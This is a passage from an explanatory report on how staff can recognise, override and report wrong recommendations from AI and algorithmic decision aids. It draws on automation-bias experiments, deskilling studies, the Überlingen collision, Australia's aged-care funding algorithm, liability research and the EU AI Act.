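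Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. For each one, they decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

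| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and ended up believing them. In the first experiment, their own treatment choices made the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the patients labeled sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the sensitive group received the drug. A physician who noticed this difference would have taken it as confirmation of the labels. To find the error, the physician had to compare just the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

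The evidence in the second experiment was easier to interpret. On average, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of those 19 recover without the drug. They still rated the drug as moderately effective for that group.

Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians in the first experiment how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between neutral and somewhat reliable. Neither these ratings nor the physicians' general attitudes towards AI predicted how often they gave the drug. An organisation that evaluates a training course by asking staff how much they trust AI may therefore learn little about how they will act on its advice.

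The experiments were deliberately artificial. Participants had no patient histories, no medical knowledge of the disease and no information about whether the system had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system could have been reasonable in those circumstances, but argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug. Participants also reported their own profession through a survey platform.

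Staff often don't find out on the job whether a system's recommendation was right. If a patient recovers after an unnecessary treatment, for example, the recommendation to treat can look correct. Training can show staff the right answer alongside the system's advice.

### What practising with failures can teach

The most direct evidence on training comes from older research on industrial automation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They excluded one student who did not follow the instructions. When something failed, a software aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

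All participants learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the group, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training. These participants recorded every fault they found, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute round how well they had done. The aid made no mistakes while the other half trained.

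In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Among participants who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the rates were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one miss had taught the first group more than the warning had. In a hospital or a control room, a first miss could lead to an injury, which is a good reason to let staff experience one in a simulation.

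The training did not help with a different kind of error. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by members of the same team with the opposite result. People who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs.

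These were small experiments with students, and Bahner and colleagues tested participants on the same day as the training, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts. Later work at the same institute supports the general finding. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) both found that experiencing a failure affects people more than experiencing correct advice.

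A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The 74% who ordered the wrong repair fit that conclusion, but the large drop in missed faults does not, unless "prevent" means eliminating every error. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, describes an older flight-simulator study in which participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system performed better than a control group. Training seems able to reduce particular errors, but an organisation should expect some to remain.

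### A training sequence

The steps below combine these findings with the arithmetic of overrides. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Teach the system's inputs and known gaps. Staff need to know which records it reads, how often it updates, which cases its developers built it for and how it has failed before. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of physicians' responses to advice, suggests showing new users a library of test cases that illustrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, but calls the design of such training an open question. The Allegheny supervisor who had noticed that families with many earlier reports tended to get high scores had worked out one such weakness alone. A library could teach it to every new call screener.
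2. Give trainees cases to solve without the system. Bahner and colleagues did this with all their participants, so planted errors may be less useful to people who can't yet do the task by hand. About a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading that would have disproved the diagnosis. That was only three or four people, but a reminder to check would not have helped them, because they had looked at the evidence and failed to interpret it.
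3. Plant errors and explain them promptly. The errors should include warnings that never appear as well as wrong recommendations. For each one, the instructor shows the fact that exposed it and where the trainee could have found it.
4. Include plenty of cases in which the advice is right. If most of the examples are errors, trainees can do well by rejecting everything. In the spacecraft training, the aid detected eight of the ten faults and diagnosed all eight correctly. Some correct cases should contain a suspicious detail that turns out not to matter, because staff also need to learn when an objection is unfounded.
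5. Rehearse what to say to a colleague or supervisor who wants to follow the advice.

### Rehearsing an objection

A nurse who recognises a wrong recommendation may still have to persuade someone more senior. In the Nevada sepsis case, the physician who changed the treatment overheard the argument by chance. Training could have prepared the nurse to call a physician as soon as the charge nurse repeated the instruction.

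In the early 1980s, airlines began teaching junior crew members to question a captain's decisions, as part of what became known as crew resource management. Hospitals later adopted similar methods. No published study seems to have tested whether such training makes staff more likely to contest AI advice, or more likely to be right when they do.

Adding a second person does not guarantee that anyone will challenge a wrong suggestion. In the flight-simulator research that *Check the box!* describes, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 review, says that physicians who disagree with each other learn to explain their reasoning, which can reveal errors and blind spots on either side. It also reports a proposal to train physicians for disagreements with AI.

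A trainee in the sepsis case might practise saying:

> She has a dialysis catheter, and the protocol doesn't account for that. A large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. I'm holding the fluids, and I need a physician to see her now. Will you call, or shall I?

The trainee gives a fact that the other person can verify in seconds, explains the danger, and asks for something specific. She doesn't have to argue that the software is bad or that the patient doesn't have sepsis. If the charge nurse repeats the instruction, the trainee states the fact once more and makes the call herself.

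With a colleague of equal rank, a question may be enough:

> The system is using her blood pressure from 06:00. I've just measured it and it's much lower. Can we look at her together before we rely on that score?

Whoever plays the colleague should sometimes have a good answer to the trainee's objection. For example, the charge nurse might reply that a physician has already seen the catheter and ordered a small, closely monitored dose. The trainee then has to judge whether this resolves the concern and, if it does, practise withdrawing the objection.

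### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system may gradually become worse at the work it does for them, which researchers call deskilling. Deskilling would also make it harder for them to override wrong advice, because they need some skill of their own to recognize it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025) describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations that physicians in Poland carried out without AI, and compared those from before and after the introduction of such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which physicians found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

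This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. For example, physicians may have examined different kinds of patients without AI once the system was available. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing and says such studies do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more. Among the seven less experienced physicians, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal.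 Among the six experienced physicians, it changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

In the less experienced group, the physicians who already found more polyps did most of the later examinations. If each physician had kept their original detection rate, this change in who did the examinations would alone have raised the group's figure to about 36%. The observed 36.3% is therefore weak evidence that the group learned something lasting from the AI. The study's statistical model, which accounts for differences between physicians, found no significant change.

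The study also does not rule out some loss of skill. The 95% interval for the experienced physicians is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced physicians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies also measured unassisted work at different times. Budzyń and colleagues measured it while physicians were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using the system. That would help little in a hospital that uses AI every day and suddenly loses it in a failure. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline, although physicians may have been improving with practice over the same period.

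Trainees may be affected differently because they are still acquiring the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better quality measures in the later independent work of physicians who had trained with AI than in that of physicians who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six physicians. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) raises the possibility that people lose skills without noticing. If so, asking staff whether they still feel competent would not reveal the loss.

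#### What hospitals did in 2026

Hospitals responded to the concern before researchers had settled how serious it was. Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Specialist societies have acted too. Pedersen and colleagues cite a new European curriculum for the safe use of AI in endoscopy. No published results seem to show whether any of these measures preserves skill.

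Hospital leaders disagree about how much it matters if clinicians lose skills by relying on AI. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to retain and observed that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable. Nabil Chehade of MetroHealth, a surgeon, recalled similar fears about colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He said the technology improved over the next 15 to 20 years until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

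Chehade's example shows that technology can make some lost skills unnecessary. But staff will need to recognise a system's mistakes for as long as the system makes them and the organisation relies on staff to catch them.

Regular unassisted practice is an obvious precaution, but practising on real patients can put them at risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which physicians found an adenoma in 54.8% of colonoscopies with AI and 40.4% without it. A hospital that switched the AI off for practice might miss some of these growths. Recorded examinations and simulators avoid this problem. They also let the hospital give everyone the same cases and see whether unassisted results decline from year to year.

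### A sample exercise and pass mark

This invented exercise is for nurses and physicians who use a system that warns of sepsis and recommends a first step. Trainees first solve ten cases without the system, then work through practice cases with immediate feedback. The scored test has 60 new cases, spread over several sessions. For each one, the trainee sees the system's output and the patient's record, and can ask for a bedside observation. Two experienced clinicians have agreed on the right action in advance.

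The system is wrong in 20 cases and right in 40:

- In ten cases, it gives a wrong recommendation. One patient is flagged for a large volume of fluid, but a nursing note mentions dialysis.
- In ten cases, it misses a patient who needs help. Someone has typed a blood pressure of 118 instead of 78, so no warning appears, although the bedside monitor shows the true figure.
- In 20 cases, it gives a correct recommendation. One of these patients is also on dialysis, but the system recommends only a blood test, which dialysis gives no reason to withhold.
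- In 20 cases, it correctly gives no warning. One patient has a fast pulse after physiotherapy, and it returns to normal within minutes.

To pass, a trainee must override at least 15 of the 20 wrong outputs, including at least six of each kind, and no more than three of the 40 correct ones. That means a catch rate of at least 75% and a false override rate of at most 7.5%. To rule out guessing, an override counts as a catch only if the trainee names the evidence that the output is wrong.

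The limits are based on the nine-to-one ratio calculated earlier for a system that is wrong 10% of the time. The table shows what would happen at work if trainees kept their test rates.

| Trainee | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Right decisions in the test | Error rate at work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just meets both limits | 15 of 20 | 3 of 40 | 87% | 9.3% | Pass |
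| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 | 67% | 10% | Fail |
| Is often suspicious | 18 of 20 | 10 of 40 | 80% | 23.5% | Fail |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 40 of 40 | 33% | 90% | Fail |

The suspicious trainee catches more errors than the trainee who passes, and scores 80% on the test, which many courses would accept. But that single score doesn't show that the same habits would more than double the error rate at work, where correct advice is much more common than in the test.

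A hospital might set a looser limit for cases when the system has given no warning, because calling a physician to a patient who turns out to be well takes a few minutes, whereas missing sepsis can be fatal. It should keep the strict limit for cases when rejecting a recommendation could harm the patient.

Chance also affects the result. Someone who overrides 15% of correct advice in the long run, twice the limit, still has about a 13% chance of rejecting three or fewer of 40 correct suggestions. Individual testing is even harder with more accurate systems. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a trainee who catches 75% of errors has to keep the false override rate below about 1.5%, and 40 cases are too few to demonstrate that. The hospital would have to pool results from many staff and judge the training by the group's performance.

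Trainees know this test contains errors, and a third of its outputs are wrong, so they will probably be more alert than on an ordinary shift, when the system may have been right all week. A later simulation could present a long run of correct outputs and then one failure without warning, as Bahner and colleagues did with their tenth fault.

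## Giving staff the authority, time and protection to override

Training is of little use to a nurse who recognises a wrong recommendation but has no authority to override it. The California nurse who doubted a sepsis alert but complied with it was following her hospital's rules. If an organisation doesn't decide in advance who can override a recommendation, staff have to argue about it at the bedside, where rank may count for more than evidence.

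### What the rules need to settle

- Who may override. The person who knows the missing fact may be the most junior one present. If only senior staff may override, junior staff need a fast way to reach them.
- Whether anyone else must approve. Approval can apply to every override or only to those that could do serious harm.
- What happens while people disagree. Waiting is also a decision, and it can be the wrong one, so the rules should name an interim action.
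- Who can stop the system. An override corrects one case, whereas a fault like the false zeros in Allegheny County affects thousands. Somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the system off, and staff need a way to work without it.
- How much time staff have. A reviewer who must clear 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each.

The last point matters most where recommendations arrive in bulk. Knight's article *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, from the software vendor CureIS Healthcare, describes health insurers whose systems may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases and approve the rest in batches. The log then shows a name and a time for each decision, although nobody may have examined the recommendation.

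People who do the work should help to write these rules. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes this point about emergency triage in Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. He argues that a hospital needs both a nurse who specialises in computer systems and one who works in triage, because the first may not be the clinical expert.

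For a case like the one in Nevada, where a nurse refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, a hospital's rule might read:

> Any nurse or physician may hold a treatment recommended by the sepsis system if they first say why it could harm this patient. The nurse calls the duty physician at once, and the physician decides within ten minutes. Until then, staff take blood for tests, check blood pressure every two minutes and give any undisputed treatment. If the physician has not answered after five minutes, the nurse calls the intensive-care team. The senior nurse on each shift may switch the recommendations off for the whole ward if they seem faulty, and must then start hourly manual checks and tell the duty manager.

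The times are invented, and a hospital would set its own based on how quickly such patients can deteriorate. Under the rule, a nurse can stop a treatment but not order a different one. Many people can safely be allowed to stop a treatment, because the hold lasts only minutes and brings a physician to the bedside.

### Four rules for overriding

Organisations can choose among four basic rules, and each encourages a different mistake.

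| Rule | Mistake it invites | Where it may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Free override: staff act on their own judgement | Staff dismiss correct advice, sometimes unread | The action is easy to reverse, and staff often know facts the system lacks |
| Override with a reason: staff must record why | Staff follow wrong advice to avoid the paperwork, or pick whichever reason is quickest | Staff have a minute to spare, and somebody reads the reasons |
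| Second-person approval: a colleague or supervisor must agree | Help comes too late, or staff stop asking | A wrong override could do serious harm, and the approver is close at hand |
| No override: staff must follow the system | The system's errors go through even when staff can see them | Seconds count, several people must act together, and the system has proved reliable |

Requiring a second person to approve overrides helps only if that person can tell good overrides from bad ones. In the break-even calculation, the first team's 60 correct and 45 wrong overrides in 1,000 cases cut the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. If a supervisor approves 54 of the correct overrides and only 18 of the wrong ones, the error rate falls further, to 6.4%. If the supervisor knows nothing about the cases and approves two-thirds of each kind, 40 correct and 30 wrong overrides go through, and the error rate is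 9.0%, which is higher than with no approval step.

Whoever approves an override needs access to the facts behind the objection. A physician at the bedside can look at a patient's dialysis catheter, while a manager on the telephone hears only that a nurse disagrees with the AI's recommendation.

An organisation can also require approval for overrides in one direction only, as Allegheny County did for closing a report with a very high score. This makes sense when one kind of wrong override does much more harm than the other. But it also makes the system's recommendation easier to follow than to override in those cases, so the organisation should check whether staff miss more of the system's errors there.

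### When following the system is safer

After a mid-air collision in 2002, aviation authorities adopted the rule that a person should not always have the final say in an emergency.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, but the pilots had to decide whether to follow its instructions, as anyone who receives an automated recommendation must.

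Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last minute before the collision in its 2004 report. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, and a more senior pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev kept descending, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands.

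The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for their choice. Their operating manual said that correctly following controllers' instructions was the most important means of avoiding a collision, and that TCAS was an additional aid. The investigators found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company, which had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. Maintenance that night had also disabled the main telephone lines and degraded the controller's collision warning system.

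The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. The controller's order to descend might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, as he expected, and the TCAS commands would probably have worked if both crews had obeyed them. Neither crew could tell which instruction the other had chosen, and there was no time to ask.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, clarified in 2003 that pilots must follow a TCAS command at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. When a crew reports that it is following such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

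This rule suits TCAS because crews have only seconds to act, their actions must fit together, and the system usually has better information than the pilots or the controller about the one narrow problem it handles. The rule also lets pilots disregard a command if they can see that it would cause a crash. Few recommendations in hospitals or social services meet all these conditions. For example, a physician who rejects a suggested diagnosis does not normally make someone else's correct action dangerous.

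If half of a control-room team follows an automated shutdown procedure while the other half tries to keep the plant running, the result could be worse than either plan. In that kind of work, one person should decide for everybody and announce the decision aloud.

### A care algorithm that assessors could not overrule

Australia adopted a no-override rule for a decision that takes days or weeks. In a headline on 22 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC asked why clinicians could not override inaccurate algorithm decisions. ModernAction's *Why can't clinicians override inaccurate algorithm decisions?* (2026) preserves the headline, which doesn't name the scheme but almost certainly refers to Support at Home, which funds care for older people who want to stay in their own homes. In the same week, the World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), a strongly partisan source, discussed an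 ABC programme on the country's aged-care schemes.

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth between about A$10,700 and A$78,100 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it is not machine learning in the usual sense.

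Documents that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that, since 1 November 2025, assessors who recommend continuing home support have had to accept the level the algorithm produces. They can still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but must give a reason. They cannot move someone from level 3 to level 4, even if they think the person needs more help. For that decision, the algorithm is no longer decision support as defined here, because the assessor cannot change the level.

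#### The case for consistency

The department's main argument is fairness. Two people with similar needs should receive the same funding, whoever assesses them, and letting assessors override freely could make the result depend on the assessor. A fixed rule also makes the department accountable for the result, since it cannot blame an individual's judgement. The department also believed it had no choice, because the legal rules it was applying set strict criteria for each level.

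The bail court evidence gives the general argument some support. Most judges made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm, so an employer whose staff did the same could reduce errors by restricting overrides. But that comparison used measured outcomes for an algorithm with known performance, and the Australian department had no comparable evidence.

The consulting firm Taylor Fry had reviewed data from a 2023 pilot of about 22,000 assessments. In its report, which was among the released documents, the firm mainly assessed whether the data could support a system working alongside human funding decisions. It advised that such systems should run for a time without affecting anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The department later cited the 22,000 assessments in answer to the question of how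 it knew the algorithm would give the right result.

A no-override rule also cannot make assessments fully consistent. The algorithm gives identical answers the same level, but assessors still use judgement when they fill in the form and choose among its 11 clinical tests, so two assessors may describe the same person differently. An assessor who expects the algorithm to produce too low a level might also be tempted to describe the person as frailer, in effect overriding the algorithm without recording it. The released documents contain no evidence that this happened, but it would be harder to detect than an override with a recorded reason.

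#### What followed

The department left two ways to contest a result. Officials could correct an error in the assessment within 42 days, and the older person could request a review within 28 days of the decision. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and a further 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. People who expect to win are more likely to ask for a review, so this does not mean that 59% of all funding levels were wrong.

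On 26 October 2026, Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the department had run the system unreasonably. In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he said that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he recommended changing the law so that the officials who approve assessments could substitute their own decision if the algorithm's was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. He also noted that the trials the department cited had used earlier versions of the tool.

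His investigation did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. It did find that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An unqualified assessor could make many wrong overrides, so the department would need to check qualifications before it restored assessors' authority to override.

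In July, the government announced a procedure that lets assessors refer wrong results to the department, but Anderson doubted it would be enough. Ministers expect a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. A Senate committee has since called for a law that lets clinicians override the result during the assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

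The choice between these routes depends partly on who is worse off until a mistake is corrected. A wrong override made on the spot by an assessor costs public money until somebody finds it, while waiting for a later review to change the level may leave a frail person without care for months. The department could limit the cost of wrong overrides by letting qualified assessors move a person only one level, requiring a written reason, and checking a sample of those cases.

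### Pressures against overriding

Staff with formal authority to override may still expect to suffer for using it. In August 2026, the market research firm Black Book Research surveyed 202 nurses about AI in their hospitals. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss (an error that could have harmed a patient but did not).

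The survey of 202 nurses is small and comes from a commercial firm, and TechTarget doesn't say how the firm chose them. Even if the sample was random, the true share who felt safe could be anywhere from about 31% to 45%. The other 62% didn't necessarily feel unsafe, since some may have had no opinion.

Other answers suggest that the pressure comes from managers and documentation requirements. About half (51%) said that managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said that managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. More than half (57%) had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and just over half had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of their care to avoid negative flags. If these answers are typical, nurses' efforts to avoid flags affect some of the records that hospitals use to judge AI systems.

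Uncertainty about responsibility adds to the pressure. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones, who spends a week looking for someone able to override the software that sets her shifts. The report draws on focus groups, which cannot show how common such experiences are, and the institute is a critic of the AI industry.

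*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians left much of the responsibility for trustworthy AI to their institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with AI errors.

Nurses' unions have taken up these complaints. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes strikers outside NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital carrying signs such as "Ask for a real nurse". National Nurses United, the parent union, argues that current systems raise false alarms and miss things nurses would notice, though it does not reject AI altogether. In a survey of its members, many disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments. The union is also campaigning for higher staffing levels, so it has an interest in showing that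 software cannot replace nurses. But staffing does affect overrides, because a nurse with too many patients has no time to check an alert.

#### Targets for agreeing with an algorithm

The clearest documented case of an employer penalising departures from an algorithm comes from American health insurance. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT investigated naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long an older patient would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Former employees said staff could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

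A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement. If the predicted stays averaged 20 days, staff could exceed them by an average of less than five hours. The target would also have made the algorithm look accurate, because staff were ending stays close to its predicted dates.

The Australian department chose a milder form of control, which it described as "supportive and educational". It planned to monitor how often assessors used the override function and to raise any use outside the rules with their employers as part of contract management. But an employer that depends on a government contract may discourage overrides that the department would have accepted.

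Employers have good reason to monitor overrides, since careless ones can harm people. They can avoid making the override rate a target by reviewing accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones, and asking in both cases whether the decision was reasonable given the facts available at the time. An individual's override rate is a poor measure of performance, partly because it rises when someone handles unusual cases.

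### Who takes the blame

In most legal systems, an injured patient who sues for negligence must show that the professional's care fell below a reasonable standard. Neither following nor rejecting an AI recommendation automatically determines whether the professional met that standard. Courts have decided few cases on this question, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical ones.

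In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a physician choosing a drug dose. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar protection. The law's traditional preference for standard treatment may therefore give less protection than expected to a physician who overrides AI.

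In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. In some versions, an AI system had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. For the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it and 73% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, for instance that many of its warnings were false alarms.

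A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to accept warnings she believes are false. Accepting a false warning may lead to an unnecessary scan, which seldom results in a lawsuit, whereas rejecting a true one leaves a record that the computer was right and she was wrong. Fear of liability could therefore lead her to reject fewer false alarms, even though she is just as able to recognise them.

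Participants in both experiments read short scenarios and did not hear witnesses or discuss a verdict with other jurors. Every scenario involved a patient who had come to harm, so neither study could show how much credit a professional receives for an override that saves a patient. Such overrides rarely reach a court.

Blame can also fall on the people who design the work. After the Überlingen collision, a man who had lost his wife and two children killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the collision. The controller had given the fatal instruction, but the managers were responsible for his working alone with degraded equipment.

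Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Agyei's "accountability vacuum" is a gap in how organisations assign and carry out these responsibilities, even where the law applies. A hospital can close part of that gap by stating in writing who is responsible for choosing the system, for its data, for its maintenance and for the decision about each patient. It can also promise not to discipline staff for a reasonable override that turns out badly. This cannot stop a patient from suing, but it removes the threat of discipline, which staff are likely to face before a lawsuit.

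### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include many that help decide public benefits, emergency triage and court cases, as well as many medical devices.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or similar means.

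Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer that lets staff override a system but gives them no time to check its recommendations would struggle to show that it had provided that support. The Act does not require that every user be free to override alone, so an employer could probably give the final authority to a competent, available supervisor. A complete ban on overriding would be much harder to justify.

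For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act usually requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Unlike second-person approval of overrides, this check applies to accepting the system's output. The same rule could suit other recommendations that would do grave harm if wrong.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including medical devices.

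The Act also covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, and its preamble excludes software that just follows rules written by people. An algorithm like Australia's might therefore fall partly or wholly outside the Act, even though a rule against overriding the score affects an older person the same way however the score is produced.

The United States has no general federal law that gives professionals a right to override AI at work. The rules that come closest govern health insurers. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans, a plan may use an algorithm to assist a decision but must consider the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional to make such decisions. Arizona's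 HB 2175, which Knight cites, took effect in July 2026 and requires a medical director to review each case individually and use independent medical judgement before the insurer denies it.

These laws protect the judgement of the insurer's reviewer but give no new authority to a hospital nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert. They also set no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could appoint a qualified physician to every case and still allow 72 seconds for the decision.

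## Reporting missing context and unsafe suggestions

A correct override protects one patient or one family, but the system will repeat its mistake until somebody tells the people who maintain it. In Allegheny County, call screeners worked around many of the scores that faulty database queries had distorted, yet the fault lasted two and a half years. Each worker saw a few odd scores among many ordinary ones, so only somebody who collected the odd scores from different workers could have noticed a common cause.

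### Three levels of urgency

Staff need one route for reporting a wrong entry in a single record and another for reporting a fault that could injure someone the same day. The times in the table are suggestions, and each organisation would set its own.

| Report | Who receives it | How fast | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note on one case | Colleagues who handle the case next, and whoever can correct the record | Before the shift ends | The override itself, and a corrected entry |
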